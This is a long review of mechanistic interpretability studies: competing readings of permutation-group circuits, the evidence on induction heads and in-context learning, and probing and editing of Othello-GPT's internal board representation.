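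A low guarantee is weak evidence against a reading, since the coset program guaranteed nothing even though the neurons in all 100 networks were constant on cosets. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence in favour, because it requires the real weights to be close to the idealised ones. The ρ-set reading therefore has strong support in about half of the S₅ networks. It does worse on A₅, the group of even permutations of five items, where 78% of the networks did not fit. The two earlier descriptions apply to far more networks but leave out most of what is needed to predict the output.

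### Whether modular addition shaped the first reading

Chughtai's team may have found matrix multiplication because modular addition had led them to expect it. Two of the three had worked on the modular addition study, and they write that their methods closely follow it. In an appendix, the team also reports that a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed clusters corresponding to cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method involves randomness, so they thought it was hard to say whether the clusters meant anything.

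However, the idea for the algorithm seems to have come from mathematics. The acknowledgments credit a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw the connection between representation theory and S₅, and credit Marks with the core idea. If Marks had it before anyone examined a trained network, the match with the logits confirmed a prediction. But counting cosets predicts similar logits, so even then the match could not show which of the two readings is right.

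The papers support the claim that the tests adapted from modular addition measured which representation a neuron used but not how it combined the matrix entries. They don't establish that expectation made the earlier team miss the cosets. Stander's team began with the same kind of Fourier analysis, also noticed the representations first, and found the cosets only when they looked at the raw inputs to the neurons.

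Modular addition also helped with the third reading. Wu's team guessed how a neuron's output weights should relate to its input weights by analogy with the circuit Yip and colleagues had found for that task. The guess held when they checked it against the weights.

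## Induction heads and the explanation of in-context learning

Researchers know the exact rule behind modular addition and permutation groups, but language models learn from ordinary text, where nobody can list every possible input or work out the ideal prediction for each. The best-known circuit in these models is the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

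Researchers have claimed that induction heads exist in nearly every transformer language model, that they perform induction, and that they explain most of *in-context learning*. In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The claim about in-context learning is the most ambitious of the three, and the case for it depends heavily on how researchers measure such learning.

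### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. We can write this as A B … A, ignoring that a real model would split "Dursley" into fragments. To predict B next, the model has to find the earlier B from the position of the second A. But before the first attention layer, the vector at B has no information about the token before it, so nothing connects B with A. Two heads in different layers solve this problem.

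1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it reads the identity of A and adds it to B's vector.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that matches any position whose previous token was A.
3. The key at B includes what the previous-token head wrote there, so the induction head gives B most of its attention.
4. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the logit of B.

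The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. It can also produce wrong predictions. At the start of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that models got worse at predicting this "Potter" once they had induction heads, because they predicted another "Dursley".

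Two models can both have induction heads without sharing a circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson's team saw evidence of a circuit in which the earlier head, working at the second A, attends to the first A and copies its *position*. The induction head then moves that position forward by one token and attends there. This requires the residual stream to contain position information, which it doesn't in the team's own models.

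### A rule described after the circuit

Elhage and colleagues first identified induction heads in 2021, as Yin and Steinhardt (2025) note in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They analysed a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and worked out from its weights how one such head operates. Olsson and colleagues, who were much the same group, acknowledged that the original definition was vague. The group had found several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and named the heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, which infers that if B followed A before, it will probably do so again.

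Nobody had predicted the circuit, but its rule resembles much older methods. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed table of how often each word followed the preceding one or more words in a large body of text. An induction head gets its evidence from the prompt instead. Prediction by partial matching, a text compression method from the 1980s, does the same by looking up what followed earlier occurrences of the last few characters in the same file. An engineer who wanted to exploit repetition in text might well have proposed the rule. It would have been harder to guess that two heads would divide the work, since that division comes from the way attention works.

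The rule is also more selective than plain copying. One-layer transformers have heads that raise the probability of any earlier token that could plausibly come next, without checking which token preceded it.

### Where induction heads appear

The evidence that induction heads exist is very good. Olsson's team examined 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer. In comments published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that they reliably appeared in two-layer models without MLPs.

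These 34 confirmations are not independent, though. The team trained each model once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The smaller models still formed induction heads in the same way when the team trained them on a dataset of books instead. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports a similar regularity for other kinds of attention head in Pythia, a family of language models released for research. Each kind appears after a similar amount of training text in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

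Architecture determines whether the circuit can form at all. A head compares the current position with one other position at a time, so it can't take the token before that position into account unless an earlier head has put it there. Olsson's team tested this by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

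Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The change serves the same function as a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training than usual.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out how training builds the circuit in a simplified transformer with two attention layers. The model must read a list of labelled items, then give the label of one of them. They proved that training can change only 19 combinations of the weights, however large the model is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, every training step uses the whole distribution of data, and rotating the data would make no difference.

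In their experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching item, and one outputs that label. When the team held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner. They also proved that, with only these three free to change, the training time needed for the induction head to form grows with the square of the context length.

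This is a good account of how training finds an induction head when an induction head is the solution. The task allows few other solutions, because the answer is always in the prompt and the pairings are random, so there is nothing to memorise. With ordinary text, a model can reduce the loss in many other ways, and how soon induction heads appear depends on how repetitive the text is.

The text used to train language models is repetitive. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a training set of 41.7 billion tokens, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context, which means an induction head could predict them. The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and Murfet (2026) in which giving certain tokens more or less weight in training could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction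 heads in a model with three million parameters. Given such repetitive data and at least two layers of attention, it would be surprising if training did not produce some form of this circuit.

### Whether the heads do what their name suggests

In large models, researchers usually identify induction heads with a test rather than by tracing the circuit through the weights. They run the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, such as 7 2 9 4 7 2 9 4. At the second 7, an induction head should attend to the first 2, and at the second 2, to the first 9. The *prefix-matching score* is the average share of attention that a head gives to these expected positions. The tokens are random so that the patterns of ordinary language don't help predict the next one.

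Olsson's definition also requires the head to copy, meaning that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Later studies often leave this out. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, rank heads by attention alone. The omission matters because in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model trained by Şahin's team, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely. Olsson's team had also noticed a few such heads in their larger models and refused to call them induction heads.

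Passing both tests still leaves open how well the simple rule describes what a head does on ordinary text. Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood checked this in small models by overwriting attention scores with idealised ones. They compared the damage with that from removing the head altogether:

- Replacing the previous-token head's scores with exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage.
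- Replacing the induction head's scores with the simple rule avoided about 65%. (The rule attends to exact matches, and to the first token as well.)
- Adding a rule that matches two preceding tokens instead of one avoided another 10%.

In these models, the previous-token head does almost exactly what its name suggests, and the induction head largely does. A stricter test of a two-layer model, in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, was less favourable. Causal scrubbing patches every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant, then measures how much of the model's performance survives. According to a reader's summary, *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the simple hypothesis explained only 35%, and a revised version explained 86%, partly by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

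The figures of 65% and 35% are compatible because Scherlis replaced only the attention scores, so the rest of the head kept its real inputs, including any that the simple account leaves out. The revised hypothesis still describes something like induction, but the researchers who proposed it concede that it is neither fully specific nor fully understandable to humans. They also revised it after seeing the first version fail, which gave them more freedom to fit the data.

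Induction heads in large models can do much more than repeat text. Olsson's team picked out three examples in their 13-billion-parameter model, each with a high prefix-matching score on random tokens. One of them mostly repeats text word for word. Another helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in an earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Its score for copying random tokens is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the head that repeats text.

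The third head recognises categories. The team gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number identifies which of the four combinations the line uses. At each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the four categories.

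The team suggest that all three heads follow a looser rule, A\* B\* … A → B, where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B. Literal copying would then be the special case where they match exactly. This is plausible, but "resemble" can cover translations, categories and much else, and the team could not trace how these heads compute the resemblance. With a rule this loose, calling a head an induction head tells us little about how it works. A high score on random tokens shows that a head *can* repeat them, but the head may mostly do something else on ordinary text.

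### The case that induction heads explain in-context learning

Olsson's team proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and rated how strongly each line of evidence supported the claim. The table gives these ratings, which are often lower than their ratings for the weaker claim that induction heads are the mechanism for some in-context learning.

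| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Models up to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
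| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility only |
| The weights explain how the heads would help | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Small and large models look alike | None | None | By analogy |

The small models have one to six layers. The team measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The loss is usually lower on the 500th because the model has more preceding text to use. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss). It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

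Induction heads appeared in the same window of training as the improvement in in-context learning, along with a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the bump. The timing matches too regularly to be chance, but induction heads need not have caused the whole improvement. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that models may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other useful circuits. For the large models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots covering all of training, so they could not time the two changes precisely.

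Ablation gives the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. The results are harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, because an MLP layer may depend on the combined output of several heads. The team ran over 50,000 ablations, but none on their full-scale models, which would have taken too much compute. The causal argument for those models relies on their resemblance to models with at most six layers.

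### What the loss difference measures

People often use "in-context learning" to mean *few-shot learning*, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples and the model has to handle a new case. For example, the model should continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Olsson's team deliberately chose the broader measure because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it fails to isolate specific behaviours.

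"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports some results that should have made readers suspicious of its in-context learning score. After the score jumped during training, it was about 0.4 nats for both a tiny two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model predicts better everywhere, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score removes that advantage by subtracting one late loss from another. The score can also rise when a model gets worse. Ablating most heads other than induction heads increased it in small models, apparently because the damage to ordinary prediction left more room for in-context learning to help.

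To test what the score measures, Şahin's team calculated it separately for tokens that copying can't predict. On those tokens, the jump disappeared in an ordinary model. The score therefore mostly measures how well a model exploits repeated text, which is what induction heads do. Induction heads do drive the score, but that finding is much less surprising than the phrase "in-context learning" suggests.

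### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival explanation of few-shot learning. Separate teams led by Todd and Hendel had found that some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding this *function vector* to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any examples.

To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt used a form of patching:

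1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, and record each head's average output.
2. Make prompts with the same examples but shuffled answers, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Patch one head's average output into the model as it reads a shuffled prompt.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

The increase, averaged over tasks, is the head's function-vector score. The pair studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads on this score and the top 2% on the prefix-matching test. For a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 20 heads in each group. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the function-vector heads tended to rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction,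 and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads by rank, few-shot accuracy fell further than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had also found. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, even when they kept all the top induction heads.

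They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds mattered about equally. On the loss difference that Olsson's team had used, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models got larger.

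Yin and Steinhardt's selection method favours function-vector heads, which they chose for their effect on few-shot prompts. They chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by measuring function-vector scores on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on others. The bias also can't explain why removing induction heads did so little harm. If few-shot performance depended mainly on induction heads, removing them should have hurt it regardless of which heads they were compared with.

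The heads that score highly on both tests are more ambiguous. Keeping them in the model effectively attributes their contribution to the function vector, although they may be helping by induction. Also, the term "function-vector head" describes an effect. It means that a head's output can make a model do a task, but doesn't explain how the head identifies the task from the examples. The algorithm proposed for induction heads is much more specific, even if it explains less of few-shot learning.

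Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone towards the more complex mechanism. This fits with few-shot accuracy beginning to rise at about the time induction heads appear, long before strong function-vector heads do. They proposed testing the idea by suppressing induction heads during training.

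### Training a model not to copy

Şahin's team did something close to this. They trained two billion-parameter models on the same text, with the same starting weights. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair (the 31.7% mentioned above). They call this method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

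After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, while the HAPAX model did so only 13.3% of the time. The team also trained a control model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. It scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal did not cause the gap. At the end of training, step 19,900, the HAPAX model's accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model, and there was no sudden transition.

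The team then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that in principle require an answer from outside the prompt. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples, so the team also ran a version that excluded it from the examples. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary, answer may appear | HAPAX, answer may appear | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
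|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Overall, the HAPAX model, which could barely copy, did about as well as the ordinary one, and it did better when copying could not help. Both models began to learn these few-shot tasks at about the same stage of training. Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model and mattered for its performance. The sudden appearance of induction heads therefore can't be necessary for this kind of few-shot learning.

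The HAPAX results don't establish that suppressing copying makes a model better at abstract tasks, because HAPAX penalises some copying as well as removing the reward for it. When a token occurs for a second time and a *different* token follows it, that different token still counts towards the loss, so a model that predicts a repeat is penalised. As training went on, the HAPAX model became steadily worse at repeating natural text, and six of its ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the correct token. A model that has learned to avoid repetition has an advantage when the correct answer is never one of the answers in the prompt. This is clearest in the sentence-level tasks, where excluding the correct answer from the prompt roughly doubled the HAPAX model's accuracy and reduced the ordinary model's to almost zero.

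HAPAX did not eliminate induction completely. The model kept roughly a third of the ability to repeat random tokens, so a weaker or more gradual form of induction could still have helped. A stricter version also ignored tokens that only resembled a repeated pair, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 89% below the ordinary model's. With the answer excluded, it did significantly better than the ordinary model on 16 tasks and significantly worse on 10. The main results come from one training run per method, though two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

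Some tendency towards induction may exist before training starts. Şahin's team took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, where previous-token heads had already formed, and patched it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect was small, but three of the heads that responded most were also among the top five in the fully trained model. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining fragments into words, so a model is likely to develop them whether or not its training rewards copying.

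### Patterns that depend on context

The best recent evidence in favour of induction heads comes from tasks where the answer is in the prompt but simple copying isn't enough. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from short chunks of random tokens, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, repeated in random order. Here c is followed by a in the second chunk and by b in the third, so an induction head that attends equally to everything that has followed c can't predict which comes next. In a harder version, the chunks formed larger chunks.

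Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences from the prompt alone. The team identified induction heads by the usual test on repeated random tokens, then ablated all of them by setting their outputs to zero. Performance fell to chance in the two smaller models and dropped sharply in the largest, though it stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference.

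This is causal evidence in models far larger than those Olsson's team ablated, and it covers more than literal repetition. However, every correct answer is a token that has already followed the current one in the prompt. The result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because induction heads can be essential for choosing what to copy and still contribute little to naming the capital of Egypt. The ablation may also have disrupted more than induction. Saanum's team set the heads' outputs to zero, whereas Yin and Steinhardt preferred to replace outputs with their averages because zeroing can disrupt a model more. Saanum's team also did not exclude heads that might carry function vectors as well.

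The induction heads in earlier layers of these models were static and spread their attention over all the possible successors. Some in later layers were adaptive and learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk. The team found the same difference with a sentence that mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, then ends with "San" where the context calls for "Antonio". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". On repeated random tokens, each token has only one possible successor, so both kinds of head pass the test and get the same label.

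To find out what guides the adaptive heads, Saanum's team ablated a head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that always attends to the previous token. In the standard account, the induction head in the next layer should then have been unable to identify which tokens were successors. It still attended mostly to successors, but could hardly select the ones from the right context. The team concluded that the "previous-token head" also helps gather information about the wider context, perhaps by passing it along one token at a time. Other heads may also have supplied the previous token's identity after the ablation, in which case the experiment shows only the part of the ablated head's function that no other head could take over.

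## Othello-GPT and the claim of an internal game board

A network's internal representations are easier to check when it learns from a board game than from ordinary text, because the list of moves determines the board. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello, and several teams have reported that it keeps track of the board. If so, it has a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the data, which it uses to make predictions. Critics mostly accept that researchers can decode the board from the network's activations, but they question whether its behaviour consistently fits that board and whether it contains anything like the rules of the game.

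### The game and the network

Othello's two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. If black plays C5, the white disc at D5 lies between two black discs and turns black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6, because each of these traps a black disc against the white one at E4. A disc may change colour many times, so the last few moves are not enough to tell who owns a square.

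In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. The token for C5 doesn't show who played there, which discs changed colour or which squares are nearby. The team never gave the network the rules or a picture of the board, and they didn't train it to win.

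They trained one version on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked legal moves at random. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The figure was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team also trained a network on synthetic games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, on sequences it had never seen. (Different sequences can lead to the same board, so it may have met some of the positions.)

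Li's team got the idea of looking for a board partly from a chess study by Toshniwal and colleagues, whose language model behaved as if it tracked the position. Li's team had therefore chosen the board as a description before they looked inside the network, which makes the match more convincing, but they didn't look for any other description.

### Reading the board

The team trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates, in per cent, at the best layer for each network.

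| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Synthetic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes barely improved on the untrained network. Their errors are about what one would expect from a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colours of the discs. Since 47% of squares have a disc, guessing the colour of each disc at random would give an error rate of 23.5%. Recognising empty squares is easy, because a square outside the centre stays empty until its token appears in the game.

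The nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, recovered nearly the whole board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the probe may have computed the board itself. This concern is partly answered by the same kind of probe failing on the untrained network, even though that network's activations still carried information about the moves. However, training could have put the moves into a form that made it easier for the probe to compute the board.

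### Changing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it.

1. They ran the network on part of a game and read off the board with the nonlinear probe.
2. They chose one square and decided on a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
3. They adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe reported the new board, and repeated this in each later layer.
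4. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

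The impossible boards make the editing result much stronger evidence than the probe alone. No training game could have contained them, so the network can't have memorised what to do there. Gradient descent on activations might in principle push a network into behaviour it wouldn't normally show. But the edit targeted only the board state decoded by the probe, and the network then produced moves that suited the new board.

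### Mine and yours

In 2023, Nanda reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network's representation of the board was linear after all. Nanda had been suspicious of the original result because its methods seemed too powerful, and expected simpler methods to find any feature the network had really computed.

Nanda began with individual neurons instead of another probe, and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to white at D1 and black at E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered ones. This is strange if the network stores colours, but makes sense if it stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. On that reading, the neuron detects an opposing disc at D1 and the player's own disc at E2. It also seems to respond only when C0 is empty (Nanda numbered the squares from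 0). The three squares lie on one diagonal, so the neuron detects one way that C0 can be a legal move.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then tested the new labels, "mine", "yours" and "empty", on the synthetic network. A linear probe using these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. With the old labels, a linear probe was 75.0% accurate and a nonlinear probe 98.7%.

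Changing the labels makes such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| Player to move | Owner of disc | s | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | White |
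| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

The colour is the product of s and t, which a linear probe can't compute. Suppose the probe calculates as + bt + c and outputs "black" when the result is positive. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to c > 0. The two white cases require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, which add up to c < 0, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had learned to combine s and t itself. If so, the worry about the probe was partly right, although the probe did only this last step and not the harder task of tracking captures.

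The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, instead of running gradient descent. Over 1,000 test cases, this gave an average of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's owner, against 0.12 with gradient descent and 2.72 with no edit. For removing a disc, the averages were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73. The method worked only when they edited several layers, perhaps because later layers could still use unedited information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the linear board affects the predictions only at certain layers, mainly about halfway through the network.

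The 99.6% accuracy needs context because part of the board is easy to predict. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score should be compared with a floor, the score that simple inputs already make possible. The 2023 paper includes such a baseline, which picks the most common state of each square at each point in the game. It was right 61.8% of the time, so the probe found much more than the typical course of a game. This baseline is a better comparison than the paper's untrained network, on which the linear probe was at most 37% accurate, worse than always answering "empty".

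### What the wrong labels show about bias

This episode is good evidence that the researchers did not simply find what they expected. They first used the labels black and white, as on a real board, and the linear probe did badly. The better labels came from studying how neurons behaved. Nobody seems to have proposed these labels beforehand, though they look natural in hindsight because the rules are the same for both players.

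Part of the result confirmed Nanda's existing belief that networks represent features linearly. Chris Olah had also predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Because informed people disagreed in advance, the result was a real test of the general belief about linearity.

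The nonlinear probe is less reassuring because it identified black and white pieces with high accuracy even though the network had apparently organised its activations around "mine" and "yours". With a flexible probe, researchers can thus find their own concepts in a network that uses different but closely related ones. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

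Both sets of labels also describe the same board, so the correction doesn't change the original choice of concept. Every probe assumed 64 squares with three possible states. A person's idea of a board also includes, for example, which squares are neighbours. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes in three dimensions, neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, but the untrained network's probes also formed one, though it was jumbled. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes don't capture that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and looks for structure the probes share.

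### How the network works out the board

At each position, Othello-GPT has to compute the board from the list of moves in a few steps. It can't update the board after each move, as a person would, because passing the updated board from one move to the next would take at least one layer per move, and the model has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Nanda and colleagues explained how the model does the easiest part, finding the empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy the earlier moves to the current position, and each of these moves marks its square as no longer empty. A probe for "empty" was 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% after them. The weights are consistent with this account. Averaged over the 60 squares, the heads' output for a played move has a cosine similarity of −0.86 with the direction for "empty", where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

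Working out who owns a disc is harder. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The team found directions for the discs that had just changed colour. When they subtracted the direction for one of these discs, as if it had not changed colour, the average number of errors on the resulting board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This suggests that the network uses captures in its calculation, but it doesn't explain how the network finds them.

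jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed an answer after a project in a training programme that Nanda supervised. The team concluded that the network probably uses a large number of independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer follows this rule:

If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 both have discs on them, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

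"Theirs" refers to the player who has just moved, since the next prediction is for the opponent. The rule is a sensible guess because every legal move captures something, and a disc at A4 captures along this line if the line ends in another disc of the same colour. But the neuron doesn't check all of this, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the internal board. An earlier neuron prevents some errors by suppressing this one when B4 is empty. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

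The probes show the same kind of correction on a larger scale. Across the first five layers, the network's estimate of who owns a square often rises and falls before it settles, as it would if the network were summing the outputs of many unreliable rules.

The network appears to use neurons that recognise patterns to get from the board to legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that make some move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. The team found 610 neurons that each recognised a group of arrangements for one move with an F1 score above 0.99 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered about 75% of all the arrangements. Ablating one of them in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, but in the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, perhaps because these neurons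 help to give all legal moves equal probability.

A third group of neurons responds mainly to the move number. This is a useful shortcut, since edge and corner moves are rarely legal early in a game.

These findings are consistent with an internal board, because many of the rules work by changing it. They count against the idea that the network applies one compact rule to all captures. The team call the report interim and say they can't rule out such a rule existing alongside the others.

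The word "heuristic" also covers both the rule for A4, which is a guess that can fail, and the 1,036 arrangements, which would determine the legal moves exactly if the network recognised them all. A programmer would write a loop that checks eight directions from every square, but a transformer has no loop and must make all the checks with separate neurons. A long list of local patterns may be how such a network implements the rule for legal moves. The match with human knowledge is thus much closer for the board than for the procedure that produces it.

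The board also doesn't explain every prediction. If the network always computed the board first, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the reverse, and increasingly so as games went on. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal, a simpler test may be enough. Yet editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

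### Do different routes to the same board give the same moves?

A network could have a decodable board and still behave inconsistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that checking whether the next move is legal is a poor test of consistency. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, where players drop discs until the board is full. Any column is legal until it fills up. A program that picked columns at random, with no record of the game, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of states.

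They devised two tests based on longer continuations. The *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The *distinction* test takes two different boards and looks for continuations that are legal on one but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's implied differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces. A move counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%.

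| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of the game | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

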